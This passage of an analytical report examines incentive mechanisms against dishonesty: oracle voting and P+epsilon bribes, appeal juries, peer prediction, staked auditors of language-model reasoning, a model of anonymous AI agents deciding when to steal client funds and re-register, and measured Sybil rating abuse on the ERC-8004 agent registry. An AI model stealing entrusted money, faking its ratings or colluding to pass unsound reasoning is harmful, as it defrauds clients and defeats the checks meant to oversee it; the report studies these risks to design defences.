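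Voters who can't talk to one another need an obvious answer to converge on, which game theorists call a Schelling point. The true answer is usually the most obvious one, which is probably why the system gets most questions right. It is least reliable when the truth is unclear, as with "permanent", or when voters have reason to think that a few large holders favour a different answer.

Hiding votes until everyone has committed stops voters from copying one another, and UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025) argues that this solves the problem and makes honesty "mathematically optimal". But voters still have to guess what the majority will do, and can use market prices, public arguments and the known preferences of large holders. *SoK* warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early. If everyone expects a false answer to win, hiding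 votes doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes a way to exploit these payoffs, an idea he credits to Andrew Miller. P is what a voter normally earns by siding with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount. The attacker promises to pay P + epsilon to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses.

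UMA also fines the minority, so the bribe has to cover the fine as well. Suppose the attacker promises 16 UMA for every 10,000 staked:

| | True answer wins | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the true answer | +2.5 | −10 |
| Votes for the false answer | −10 + 16 = +6 | +2.5 |

The bribe makes voting for the false answer better in both columns, so lying is now a dominant strategy. If all the voters see this, the false answer wins and the attacker pays nothing.

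The attacker still needs enough money to make the promise credible. The true answer can win only if at most 35% of the tokens (7 million out of 20 million) oppose it, so the attacker would never owe more than 11,200 UMA. (With 35% in the minority, a winning voter's share of the fines rises to 5.4 UMA, still less than 6.) The attacker could lock that amount, about $22,000 at $2 a token, in a program that pays out automatically and get it back afterwards.

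UMA's article says that bribes are unenforceable because nobody can verify a vote until after the fact. That would stop a briber who wanted proof before the vote ended, but this bribe requires proof only afterwards, when the voters have already revealed their votes.

Voters may not behave as predicted in the table. They might distrust the program, think it wrong to take the bribe, or worry that a scandal would reduce the value of their tokens. As on Ethereum, this last worry hardly affects small holders. It matters more to a holder with 3 million UMA, who is promised a bribe of 4,800 UMA. If that holder's vote could decide the result, the bribe would not cover the loss from a fall of more than 0.16% in the token's price. Concentrated holdings therefore protect against this particular attack, but they also reduce the number of people an attacker needs to win over.

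The defenders could make a matching promise to compensate those who vote for the truth if it loses. Every voter would then want to be in the minority, so neither answer would be likely to reach 65%. UMA's rules allow a question to be deleted after four failed rounds.

### Appeals to a larger jury or an outside judge

Kleros, an online arbitration service, uses appeals to make bribery expensive. It draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and a larger stake gives a better chance of selection (Lesaege, Ast and George, *Kleros Short Paper*, 2019). Jurors who disagree with the outcome lose tokens to those who agree with it. The loser of a case can pay to appeal to a jury with one more than twice as many members, and the final ruling determines who gains and loses tokens at every level.

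Appeals work well against an attacker who simply owns a lot of tokens. Someone with 30% of the stake has a 22% chance of controlling a jury of three. After four appeals the jury has 63 members, and the chance of controlling it is below 0.1%.

Appeals are less effective against the conditional bribe. Suppose a promise of $100 is enough to sway a juror. The attacker has to promise $300 to the first jury of three, then make the same offer to each member of juries of 7, 15, 31 and 63, for a total of $11,900. If the attacker stops early and the next jury votes for the truth, the attacker has to pay the earlier jurors. But if the attacker can fund the whole series, lying is dominant for the last jury too, and the attacker pays nothing. Appeals increase the money an attacker must have available and give opponents time to respond, but they don't remove the false equilibrium. UMA could gain little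 by adding appeals, because it already puts every vote to all of its stakers.

Liu and colleagues propose allowing appeals to a trusted reviewer outside the vote. Token holders would still decide disputed questions, but their stakes would stay locked for a while afterwards. Anyone could post a bond to have the reviewer examine the result, and the reviewer could confiscate the stakes of those who had voted for a false answer. The review wouldn't reverse the payout, but the confiscated money could compensate traders who had lost money because of the false answer.

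To deter an attack, voters must stake enough that anyone who controls the vote would lose at least as much as a false answer would gain them. If a false answer would gain an attacker $1 million and 65% of the votes are enough to win, the total stake must be at least $1 million / 0.65, or about $1.54 million. Liu and colleagues compared UMA's actual stakes with the value of open bets in about 3,000 challenged markets. In 24 of them, the potential gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. Even in the other markets, a successful attacker under UMA's present rules forfeits nothing and loses money only if the token's price falls.

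Voters would also need to be paid for checking the evidence. Liu and colleagues estimate that if checking costs each voter about $1, total rewards of $120 or less would be enough in 99% of the markets that UMA's stakes could secure. One forfeited $750 bond would cover those rewards.

With such a reviewer, the penalty for lying no longer depends on how other people vote, so a large enough stake can make honesty the dominant strategy. However, Liu and colleagues assume that somebody appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always gets it right. The design also occasionally needs the central authority that token voting was supposed to replace. It doesn't help with the Iran market, because a reviewer can't fairly punish people for misreading a word with no agreed meaning. Liu and colleagues leave such ambiguous questions out of their analysis.

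### Paying for informative reports

Sometimes no reviewer could find out the truth, even in principle. For example, only the buyer knows whether a purchase was satisfactory. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a way to pay for honest reports in such cases, called peer prediction.

Paying people for agreeing with one another doesn't work well here. Suppose 80% of sellers are careful and satisfy 90% of their buyers, while the rest are careless and satisfy 40%. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the seller is probably careless, but the seller's next buyer still has a 60% chance of being satisfied. If the system pays $1 for matching the next buyer's report, the dissatisfied buyer can expect to earn more by reporting "good".

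Peer prediction treats each report as a forecast of what another buyer will say and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. After a good experience, the chance that another buyer is satisfied is 85%. So the system interprets "good" as a forecast of 85% and "bad" as a forecast of 60%. One suitable payment is $1 minus the square of the forecast's error:

| | Other buyer reports "good" | Other buyer reports "bad" |
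|---|---|---|
| Reports "good" | $0.98 | $0.28 |
| Reports "bad" | $0.84 | $0.64 |

If the other buyer is honest, a dissatisfied buyer expects $0.76 for reporting "bad" and $0.70 for reporting "good". A satisfied buyer expects $0.87 for "good" and $0.81 for "bad". Honesty pays more in both cases, even though the dissatisfied buyer's report will probably disagree with the other buyer's. The difference is only about 6 cents, but the system can multiply all the payments to cover the effort of reporting.

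Honest reporting is still only one of several equilibria. If everybody reports "good" regardless of experience, each buyer gets $0.98, and anyone who switches to "bad" gets $0.84. If everybody reports "bad", each buyer gets $0.64, and anyone who switches to "good" gets $0.28. In both cases the reports contain no information about sellers, and reporting "good" together pays more than honesty, which earns an average of $0.85. The system and the buyers also need to know the probabilities in advance.

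Jurca and Faltings (2003) designed a simpler scheme for software agents in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism*, in which broker agents buy and sell reputation information. An agent pays a broker to learn about a potential partner and can sell the broker a report after the deal. The broker pays for the report only if it matches the next one about the same partner. Agents that lie tend to lose money over time, because they keep paying for information and earn less from their reports.

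This works if agents behave consistently, so that one that cheated last time will probably cheat next time. It would fail in the example with careless sellers, because a bad experience is followed by another only 40% of the time. It also has the same uninformative equilibria. If every agent reports that its partner cooperated, all the reports match and every agent gets paid.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a payment rule that makes it unprofitable to give every item the same rating. The rule rewards two raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts a penalty based on how often they agree on unrelated items. Two people who always say "good" agree just as often on unrelated items, so they earn nothing. But raters could still earn money by coordinating on another feature of each item, such as its price, without reporting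 its quality.

### Auditors of AI reasoning

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies staking and voting to the reasoning that language models write before answering. The system splits this reasoning into small segments and sends each to a panel of auditors, who may be programs, language models or people. As in UMA, the auditors cast hidden votes, here on whether the segment is sound. Human auditors have a reputation score that rises with correct votes and falls with incorrect ones. An incorrect vote also carries a risk of slashing, and the risk is higher for auditors with poor scores.

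In the paper's example, a correct vote earns 6 and a slashed vote costs 8. An honest person makes mistakes 30% of the time, and the highest chance of slashing after an incorrect vote is 50%. The expected payoffs per segment are:

- honest auditor: 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = **+3.0**
- malicious auditor, who always votes incorrectly: −0.5 × 8 = **−4.0**

Huang and colleagues calculate that an honest auditor has less than a 1 in 10⁸⁰ chance of failing to make a profit over a day with 1,440 segments.

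These figures assume that the system knows which votes are correct. If it had a reliable answer for every segment, it wouldn't need the auditors. Suppose instead that it judges each vote by the panel's majority, and that malicious auditors hold the majority and vote together. The same formula then gives very different results:

| | Honest majority gives the right verdict | Malicious majority gives the wrong verdict |
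|---|---|---|
| Honest auditor | +3.0 | 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 8 = −1.0 |
| Malicious auditor | −4.0 | +6.0 |

The honest auditor now earns money only when it makes a mistake. Reputation also increases its risk of being slashed, because the malicious auditors' scores rise towards 1 while the honest auditor's score falls towards 0.3.

Malicious auditors can win a vote without a majority because honest auditors' mistakes help them. If a share m of human auditors is malicious and the rest are wrong 30% of the time, the average auditor votes incorrectly with probability m + 0.3(1 − m). This exceeds 50% once m passes about 29%, and larger human panels are then more likely to be wrong than smaller ones. This is consistent with the paper's guarantee of correct audits with up to 30% malicious participants. That guarantee applies to whole chains of reasoning, and many of their segments go to programs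 and language models, which the analysis assumes are never malicious.

Auditors could also be lazy rather than malicious. If every auditor on a panel approved every segment without reading it, each would agree with the majority and earn 6, twice what honest work pays. Mixing in segments whose flaws are already known would make this riskier, as long as the auditors couldn't recognise those segments.

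*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the proposal, weights votes by stake and reports that the system holds up in tests with 20% of participants corrupted. Stake-weighted votes guard against Sybil attacks, but they let a few wealthy participants decide what counts as correct, as the largest holders can on UMA.

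## Agents that can abandon their identity: when a good reputation makes cheating more attractive

An AI agent that trades or pays bills for its clients temporarily holds their money. Clients entrust more money to an agent with a better record, so a good reputation raises both the income the agent would lose by cheating and the sum it could steal. Gatta and colleagues work out which grows faster. The agent they study works under a name that nobody can trace to a person or firm. After a theft, it can drop that name and register another. The agent registries described in the next section also allow this.

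### What the agent chooses between

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an agent's record. The score F measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity M measures how much evidence supports them. Together they determine the volume v(F, M), the money clients entrust to the agent each period. Volume rises with both numbers and is zero if either is zero. The same improvement in score adds more volume when maturity is higher.

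Some evidence for this last assumption comes from Agora, an anonymous online market for drugs. Janetos and Tilly (2017), in *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, found that established sellers with high ratings charged 20% more than established sellers with low ones. Among new sellers, ratings had no relation to price.

The model has five other quantities, besides the discount factor β:

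- f is the fee per unit of volume, so an honest period brings in fv.
- θ is the share of the volume that the agent can steal.
- κ is the stake, as a share of the volume.
- a is what it costs the agent per period to keep one unit of stake locked up.
- K is the cost of starting again after a theft.

An honest agent also chooses how much effort q to put in, at a cost c(q). Effort improves its next ratings, which move F up or down at a speed λ. Maturity changes at a speed ρ. If V is the value of a record to an agent that always makes the best choice, the two options are worth

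**Steal: (θ − κ)v − K + βV(newcomer's record)**

**Stay honest: (f − aκ)v + the maximum over q of [βV(updated record) − c(q)]**

V is the larger of the value of stealing and the value of acting honestly. This is a Bellman equation, which values a decision by its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the position it leads to. A thief takes θv, forfeits the stake, pays for a new name and continues as a newcomer. An honest agent collects its fee, pays for its stake and effort, and continues with a slightly different record.

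Gatta and colleagues prove that a better record is worth at least as much to an agent as a worse one. But an agent with a better record isn't necessarily safer for clients, because part of the record's value may be the chance to steal more.

### When temptation grows with the record

The comparison becomes simple if records change very slowly (λ and ρ are close to zero). Effort then hardly affects the score, so the agent makes no effort, and being honest means only not stealing.

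An agent that stays honest earns (f − aκ)v every period, which is worth (f − aκ)v/(1 − β) in total. A thief gets (θ − κ)v now. The cost of a new name and the value of a newcomer's record don't depend on how much the agent used to handle. Each extra unit of volume therefore adds (θ − κ) to the value of stealing and (f − aκ)/(1 − β) to the value of honesty. Multiplying both by 1 − β shows that temptation rises with volume when

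**(θ − κ)(1 − β) − f + aκ > 0**

Without a stake, this compares a theft, worth θ/f periods of fees, with an honest career, worth 1/(1 − β) periods. The seller in the running example could steal 100 and earned 10 per sale, so a theft was worth ten periods. With β = 0.95, an honest career was worth twenty. If detection is certain, that seller becomes more trustworthy as the business grows.

The result reverses with the numbers in one of the paper's simulations: θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, β = 0.9, a = 0.03, K = 0.05 and a newcomer's volume of 0.01. If the largest possible volume, v = 1, is $100,000 per period, the agent earns up to $6,000 per period in fees or can steal up to $70,000, and a new name costs $5,000. A theft is worth 11.7 periods of fees, more than the ten periods' worth from an honest career.

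A newcomer handles $1,000 but could steal only $700 of it, which is less than another name costs, so it stays honest and its record is worth $600. The next table applies the deterrence condition to agents with better records, assuming certain detection and no stake.

| Volume per period | Extra gain from stealing | Future income lost | Cost of a new name | Does stealing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
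| $20,000 | $12,800 | $10,260 | $5,000 | No |
| $44,600 | $28,544 | $23,544 | $5,000 | Break-even |
| $100,000 | $64,000 | $53,460 | $5,000 | Yes, by $5,540 |

Every additional $1,000 of volume adds $640 to an agent's gain from cheating and $540 to its loss. The cost of a new name keeps cheating unprofitable until the volume reaches $44,600, or v = 0.446. In the simulations, v = √(F × M), so an agent with a score of 0.8 reaches this threshold when its maturity is 0.25. A client who waits for a longer record before entrusting an agent with a large sum would therefore be choosing one with a stronger incentive to cheat.

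### How large the stake has to be

At full volume, the stake must be about $7,900, or 7.9% of volume, to cover the missing $5,540. The extra is needed because locking up the stake costs an honest agent $237 per period, or about $2,400 over an honest career, which cancels part of the deterrent.

| Stake, as a share of volume | Stealing pays above | Share of all records at which stealing pays |
|---|---|---|
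| None | $44,600 | 48% |
| 2% | $51,900 | 38% |
| 5% | $68,800 | 17% |
| 8% | Never | 0% |

The last column counts every combination of score and maturity equally, so it doesn't show how common theft would be in a real market.

A stake of 8% can be enough because the threat of losing future income provides most of the deterrence. Gatta and colleagues also calculate a threshold for a single period, in which the agent compares only what it can earn today. At full volume, deterring this agent requires a stake of (0.7 − 0.06 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.03), or about 61% of volume. They offer both thresholds as possible guides for setting stakes, but the lower one is safe only if the agent really values its future income.

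Raising the fee from 6% to about 6.6% would also remove the temptation to cheat, without any stake. This works like the price premium that Klein and Leffler recommended.

Clients could also refuse to entrust any agent with more than $44,600. In the model, however, the amount they entrust depends only on the agent's record, so they keep handing over more money even when they should expect the agent to steal it. The result is therefore a warning about clients, or software, that follow ratings mechanically. Clients who could work out the agent's incentives would stop before that limit, but they would need to know how much other clients had entrusted to the agent.

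The formula is exact only when records don't change. Gatta and colleagues therefore solve the full model on a computer, using 300 possible values each for score, maturity and effort in most of the experiments. When the speeds λ and ρ are 0.001, the simulated boundary between honesty and theft almost matches the formula. The two differ more as λ and ρ rise to 0.1 and 0.2, and temptation may then rise with reputation over some records and fall over others. Across the simulations, larger stakes and more patience generally shrink the set of records at which stealing is worthwhile.

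### Stealing under the same name

A thief can keep more of its volume by keeping its name. Suppose an agent with a perfect score and full maturity steals everything it can and gets a rating of zero. If λ is 0.1, its score falls to 0.9 and its maturity is unaffected, so its volume drops from $100,000 to about $94,900. Under a new name, its volume would drop to $1,000.

Gatta and colleagues prove that, if the values of future records are held fixed, stealing is more attractive when more of the old record survives. In the full simulations too, stealing is generally profitable at fewer records if thieves have to start again. In the extreme case where records hardly change, a thief that keeps its name can steal again every period, so the prospect of future income doesn't deter it. The stake then has to be as large as for an agent that doesn't care about the future, which is 61% of volume, or 66%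 if carrying on under the old name is free.

A market can deter theft more strongly by making it count much more against an agent's reputation than an ordinary bad rating does. But once the agent's old name is worth less than a new one, the agent will switch names, and a harsher rating has no further effect.

### What a stake does to honest agents

The 8% stake depends on *a*, the cost of keeping money locked up. If the stake costs nothing to hold, 5.5% is enough. At a cost of 5% per period, the agent needs to stake 11%. A market can reduce this cost by paying interest on stakes, as Ethereum in effect does.

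Something odd happens when a exceeds 1 − β. An agent that never withdraws its stake gets nothing from it except permission to work. Over an honest career, each dollar of stake costs a/(1 − β) dollars to hold, which is now more than a dollar. An honest agent then loses more by keeping its stake than a thief loses by forfeiting it, and a larger stake makes stealing more tempting for agents with high volumes. (The model doesn't let an agent retire honestly and take its stake home, which would make the stake more valuable.)

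Even so, the set of records at which stealing pays never grows, at least when records don't change. Gatta and colleagues prove this assuming that a is smaller than f, which keeps honest work profitable. They leave open what happens with larger holding costs. If an agent earned 6% of volume and had to stake half its volume at a cost of 15% per period, it would pay 7.5% of volume to earn 6%. More staking could then drive out honest agents or lead them to steal.

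Gatta and colleagues also find that, among agents that never steal, a larger stake never increases effort and may reduce it. Agents work hard now to attract more business later, and a stake reduces the profit from that business. With the numbers above, an extra $1,000 of volume brings in $60 without a stake, $57.60 with a stake of 8% and about $42 with one of 61%. So the smaller stake should do little harm, while the larger one cuts the reward for good work by almost a third.

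Effort also falls, or at best stays the same, as an agent's score rises, because an agent with excellent ratings has little left to gain. But a longer record increases effort, because a better score attracts more clients when there is more evidence behind it.

### If punishment is uncertain

In the model, every thief loses its stake and its record, and this assumption greatly affects the size of the stake. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, for an agent at full volume that pays for a new name only if caught.

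| Assumption | Stake needed, as a share of volume |
|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 7.9% |
| The market punishes 80% of thefts | 31% |
| The market punishes 50% of thefts | 103% |
| Punishment is certain, but β = 0.8 | 41% |

With a stake of more than 100%, clients could trust the agent only with sums smaller than its own deposit, so the agent might as well use its own money. The last row describes an agent whose future is worth five periods of income instead of ten, perhaps because its operator expects a better model to replace it soon. Clients can't observe β, so a stake that works for one operator may be far too small for another with an identical record.

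The model also leaves out luck. Ratings follow exactly from effort, so an honest agent never gets a bad rating by accident and never loses its stake by mistake. With random ratings, an honest agent could lose much of its business after a few unlucky jobs, and it might then have too little future income to deter it from stealing. The model's numbers are only illustrative for now, and Gatta and colleagues suggest adding random feedback and clients who act strategically, and testing the model on data from real agent markets.

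### Why reputation replaces the stake in another model

*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. It proposes a system for dividing the revenue from AI-generated images among the people who supplied the data, models and prompts. The system pays outside providers to train the models and generate the images on their computers, and a provider can cheat by skipping part of the work.

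On average, doing a job properly costs 60% of the pay, and a cheat avoids 80% of that cost, so cheating saves 48% of the pay. The system audits a share p of jobs. A provider who fails an audit loses the pay for that job, its stake S and some of its reputation, which lowers its future income. If R is the pay and D is the present value of the lost income, a fully forfeitable stake deters cheating when

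**S/R > 0.48/p − 1 − D/R**

With audits of 10% of jobs and no reputation, the stake has to be 3.8 times the pay. Every dollar of lost future income replaces a dollar of stake. If a failed audit costs the provider three jobs' worth of future pay, the stake can fall to 0.8 times the pay, and if it costs more than 3.8 jobs' worth, no stake is necessary. (At one point Shi and colleagues suggest that a loss equal to the saving, or about half a job's pay, would be enough. By their own formula, this is true only if the system audits more than about 32% of jobs.)

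They also ran a simulation in which 100 simple learning programs chose between honesty and cheating for 500 rounds. With no penalties, 1.2% of choices ended up honest. Requiring a stake and auditing 10% of jobs raised this to 89.1%. Adding reputation raised it to 95.7%, about the same improvement as auditing 14% of jobs instead. The programs learned from rewards the researchers set, so the result shows that the formula can guide a simple learner, but it is little evidence of how real providers would behave.

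Reputation replaces part of the stake in both models. At full volume in the earlier example, lost future income offset $53,460 of the $64,000 gain from cheating. The models differ in how much a cheat can take. A provider in AME never holds a client's money, so the most it can gain by cheating is the cost of doing the job. Per dollar of pay, it earns 40 cents by being honest and 88 cents by cheating. If θ = 0.88 and f = 0.4 in Gatta and colleagues' rule, with β = 0.9 and no stake, the result is 0.088 − 0.4 = −0.312, which is negative, so the temptation to cheat now falls as the business grows.

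So a good reputation is much better security for an agent that sells its work than for one that looks after other people's money. AME also assumes that a provider who fails an audit keeps its identity and its damaged record. If the provider could get a new name for almost nothing, D would be small and the stake would again have to be nearly 3.8 times the pay.

### The Evolution market

The people who ran Evolution, an anonymous online market for drugs and stolen card details, exploited their reputation in much this way. The market opened in January 2014. *A large-scale longitudinal structured dataset of the dark web cryptomarket Evolution (2014–2015)* (Boekhout, Blokland and Takes, 2023) describes how it ranked sellers on both the quality and the length of their records. From May 2014, the top rank required at least 500 sales, revenue of 100 bitcoins and 90% positive feedback.

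Buyers couldn't go to court if a seller cheated them, so Evolution offered escrow, with its own administrators holding the payments. According to Motherboard, the promise that this escrow would reduce fraud helped make the market popular. Digital Citizens Alliance's *Illegal Drug Market Operators’ Scam Sends Shockwaves Across DarkNet* (2015) counted 34,000 listings on Evolution in the week the market disappeared.

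In mid-March 2015 the administrators stopped all withdrawals, blaming technical difficulties, and within a week the site was gone. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, cite an estimate that the administrators took 130,000 bitcoins, then worth about $34 million. The 130,000 figure also appears in the headline of *Evolution Market Staff Member* (2015), an interview with the market's public relations man. Other estimates from that month were much lower, at $12 million in Security Intelligence's *Vanishing Species* (2015) and up to $15 million from Digital Citizens Alliance.

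The theft also showed what a seller loses by starting again. Sellers who moved to Agora, the other large market, had to open new accounts without their old ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert followed them by their public encryption keys. Most had been in the top half of the ratings before the closure, and many were in the bottom 15% just after it. Their prices fell by up to 9% on average and took about three months to recover, which cost roughly $4,800 in revenue per seller. Their sales did not surge, which makes it less likely that they had simply cut prices to attract new customers.

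Sellers also had to pay to enter. Janetos and Tilly put Agora's charge for a seller's account at about $500, and Eschenbaum and Liebert say Evolution had the same fee structure. If the seller never gets this payment back, it works like K in the model and not like a stake, even though people often call it a "vendor bond".

The lost revenue and the fee add up to a penalty of about $5,300. The sellers who moved made about 31 sales a week, which would have brought in about $7,800 at their average price and quantity. If the goods cost two-thirds of the price, a seller who took a week's payments in advance and shipped nothing would save about $5,200, almost as much as the penalty. Doing this for two weeks would save about twice the penalty.

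This is only a rough comparison, and a cheat would probably lose more. The sellers in the study kept their encryption keys, so old customers could still recognise them, while a cheat would have to hide from those customers. *Early warning signals for predicting cryptomarket vendor success* (2023) notes that the sellers who keep their identities when they move to a new market are mostly successful ones with good reputations. Only about a tenth of Evolution's sellers moved to Agora. Some cheats kept the same name. Boekhout and colleagues found 15 names that each belonged to two seller accounts on Evolution, apparently because banned sellers had registered again.

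Still, the figures suggest that ratings alone gave buyers weak protection against a seller who could collect a lot of money before shipping. Escrow protected them much better, because a seller who shipped nothing usually wouldn't get paid. But the administrators then held the money and were tempted to keep it themselves.

The administrators had put up no stake that users could claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that they charged a 4% commission and held two weeks' worth of trade at any time. Stealing everything would then bring in the same amount as 50 weeks of commission. If the police had a 2% chance of closing the market in any given week, the administrators could expect about 50 more weeks of income by staying honest, so the two options would be worth about the same. Any additional risk would make stealing more profitable. The FBI had seized the servers of many large markets in November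 2014, so the risk of closure was real.

A growing reputation would have made the theft larger without making the market more likely to survive. Users also had some warning about the administrators, who went by Verto and Kimble. A buyer told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that people should probably have expected the theft, because the two had previously run a credit card fraud forum.

Agora became the largest market after Evolution closed, and its administrators also held their users' money. But according to Janetos and Tilly, they returned the funds when they shut the market down in August 2015 over security concerns. They described the closure as temporary, so they may have wanted to protect their name for a later return, or they may just have been more honest than the model assumes.

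A stake large enough to deter the administrators would have had to be worth millions of dollars, and whoever held it would have faced the same temptation. It is easier to reduce θ, the share that the custodian can take. Bitcoin allows escrow in which two of the three parties (the buyer, the seller and the market) must sign before the money moves. The administrators can then settle a dispute but can't take the payment alone, although they could still split it with a dishonest seller.

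## ERC-8004: a public rating system for AI agents, measured

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for publishing the identities and ratings of AI agents, so that an agent can look up an unknown supplier of data or work before paying it. Its programs went live on Ethereum in January 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two networks with lower fees. Every rating and the address it came from are public, so outsiders can look for fakes in a way they never could on eBay.

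### The three registries

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* describes three public lists:

- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The number is a token that its owner can sell, so a good record can change hands.
- The *reputation registry* stores ratings from clients.
- The *validation registry* stores verdicts from independent checkers. They might repeat the job with their own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof or a certificate from secure hardware.

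A rating consists of the agent's number, the client's address, a value and up to two tags, such as "uptime", to identify what the value measures. The client can attach a file with a comment, a task reference and proof of payment, but all of this is optional. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a real rating from Base, in which a client gave an agent 100 for being "cost-effective". The comment praises the clarity of the agent's governance, and there is no sign of a task or a payment.

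The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client's feedback when accepting a task. This would have stopped rivals from posting bad ratings, but a dishonest agent could still have authorised its own fake clients. The live version has no such step, and anybody except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*).

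The standard has no official overall score, Sybil filter, payment system or slashing, and leaves these to others. Ethereum expects separate services to emerge for rating the reviewers.

### How the money moves

Agents often pay through x402, a protocol from Coinbase. A client requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, and the client repeats the request with a signed payment attached. A third party checks the payment and completes it on the blockchain, usually in USDC, a digital dollar. In the simplest case the supplier gets the money immediately, so the client is in the same position as the buyer in the single sale at the start of this report.

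Most of these payments are tiny. *코인베이스, AI 에이전트 결제 1억7600만 건인데 거래액은 7300만 달러 그쳐* (채, 2026) reports 176 million agent payments worth a total of $73 million, an average of about 41 cents.

Escrow gives the client more protection. On the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), an agent marketplace, the client's x402 payment goes to a program that holds it while the supplier works. An evaluator may check the result, and the program then either pays the supplier, minus fees, or refunds the client. ERC-8183, a separate Ethereum proposal, defines a common interface for this kind of job escrow.

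Clients can cite their payments in ratings, but few do. Xiong and colleagues found 669 ratings on Base that cite an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went into ACP's escrow. Even these ratings don't prove that the rated agent earned the money, because ACP pays suppliers at addresses that never match the ones agents declare under ERC-8004.

### What the registries contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on the three networks up to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, the fees and the related x402 payments.

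| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with any rating left after cleaning | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |
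| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% have no file, and nearly half were registered in batches of up to 182. The second row of the table overstates how many agents work, because it counts every agent that lists a service, whether or not the service responds. ASPERN, a data vendor, contacted 2,579 agent hosts and got an answer from 683.

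The ratings are hard to compare. Some reviewers score agents from 0 to 5, others score them from 0 to 100, and others record a yes or no or the agent's revenue in dollars. All 2,946 Base ratings tagged "trade" have the value 0, while those tagged "revenues" average about 1,640. An average across such tags is meaningless, and filtering by tag only partly solves the problem because reviewers use different scales even under the same tag.

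A rating without proof of payment may still be genuine, because an honest client may not bother to attach it. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether each reviewer on Base had sent anyone a payment of the type x402 uses during the study period. Only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have paid from a different wallet or tried a free service, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the remaining 94%.

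### How the study flagged Sybils

A new wallet needs a little currency to pay network fees, and the blockchain records who first sent it some. Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments back from each reviewer's wallet. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group. The study flags reviewers whose wallets belong to the same group, on one network or across several.

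This method can flag innocent people. Thousands of unrelated customers may withdraw their first coins from the same exchange wallet, and the rule has no stated exception for exchanges. A company that pays its users' first fees would also make them look like one party. An attacker can avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source, or through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain), since the rule ignores contracts as funders.

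The behaviour of particular groups of wallets is better evidence. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never used again. The main rule would miss this group.

On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about 74% of all the ratings on that network. Nearly three-quarters of these were exactly 70, which would be an odd score to pay for. For agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones raised the average by a median of 9 points on BNB Smart Chain but lowered it by 11 on Ethereum. Some flagged reviewers may therefore be automated testing services that use several wallets. Ratings from such services aren't independent opinions, but they aren't necessarily dishonest.

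So the Sybil percentages are best read as the share of reviewers with a common source of funds. Simpler counts that don't require tracing funds also show that a few addresses write a large share of the ratings. In October 2026, ASPERN's counter showed that ten addresses had written 42% of 735,701 ratings, and 81% of rated agents had only one rater.

### What a fake rating costs and what it could win

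The contract accepts almost any number as a rating, so one reviewer can set an agent's simple average to whatever they like. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 makes manipulation slower but still cheap. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings it needs to reach a target τ is

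**k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up**

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, which costs 2.7 cents on Base. The median agent needs only one because most agents have so few ratings.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a rating with what agents earn. Among Base agents whose x402 income they could identify, the median had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of a rating. The average agent payment, 41 cents, is about 150 times that cost. A fake rating costs the same for an agent that handles $1,000 jobs, so the gap grows with the size of the job.

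Under the deterrence condition, the penalty for cheating is weak. Suppose a job pays 41 cents and costs the agent 30 cents to do. An agent that takes the money and does nothing saves 30 cents. It has no stake to lose, and even if every client shuns known cheats, it can register again and buy five perfect ratings for 1.4 cents. Cheating is therefore profitable unless registering costs at least about 29 cents. The agent could also keep its name and offset a rating of zero with nine ratings of 100, which would cost 2.4 cents.

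These sums hold only if ratings win business. Xiong and colleagues write that the scores "gate real money", but they didn't measure whether clients choose agents by rating, and they leave the effect of manipulation on clients to future work. If clients ignore the scores, neither fake nor honest ratings bring an agent any business.

ERC-8004 lacks the first link in the loop from conduct to income described at the start of this report, because nothing ties a rating to a job that somebody did. If monitoring can't distinguish a real client from an invented one, the detection probability p is close to zero, however public the records are.

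### Repairs

Xiong and colleagues discussed their findings with the standard's developers before publication, and they recommend changes to it. They want the identity registry to have a common test of whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders. They also suggest a list that gives each rating tag a fixed unit and range.

Their other recommendations aim to make manipulation harder, and each has a limit:

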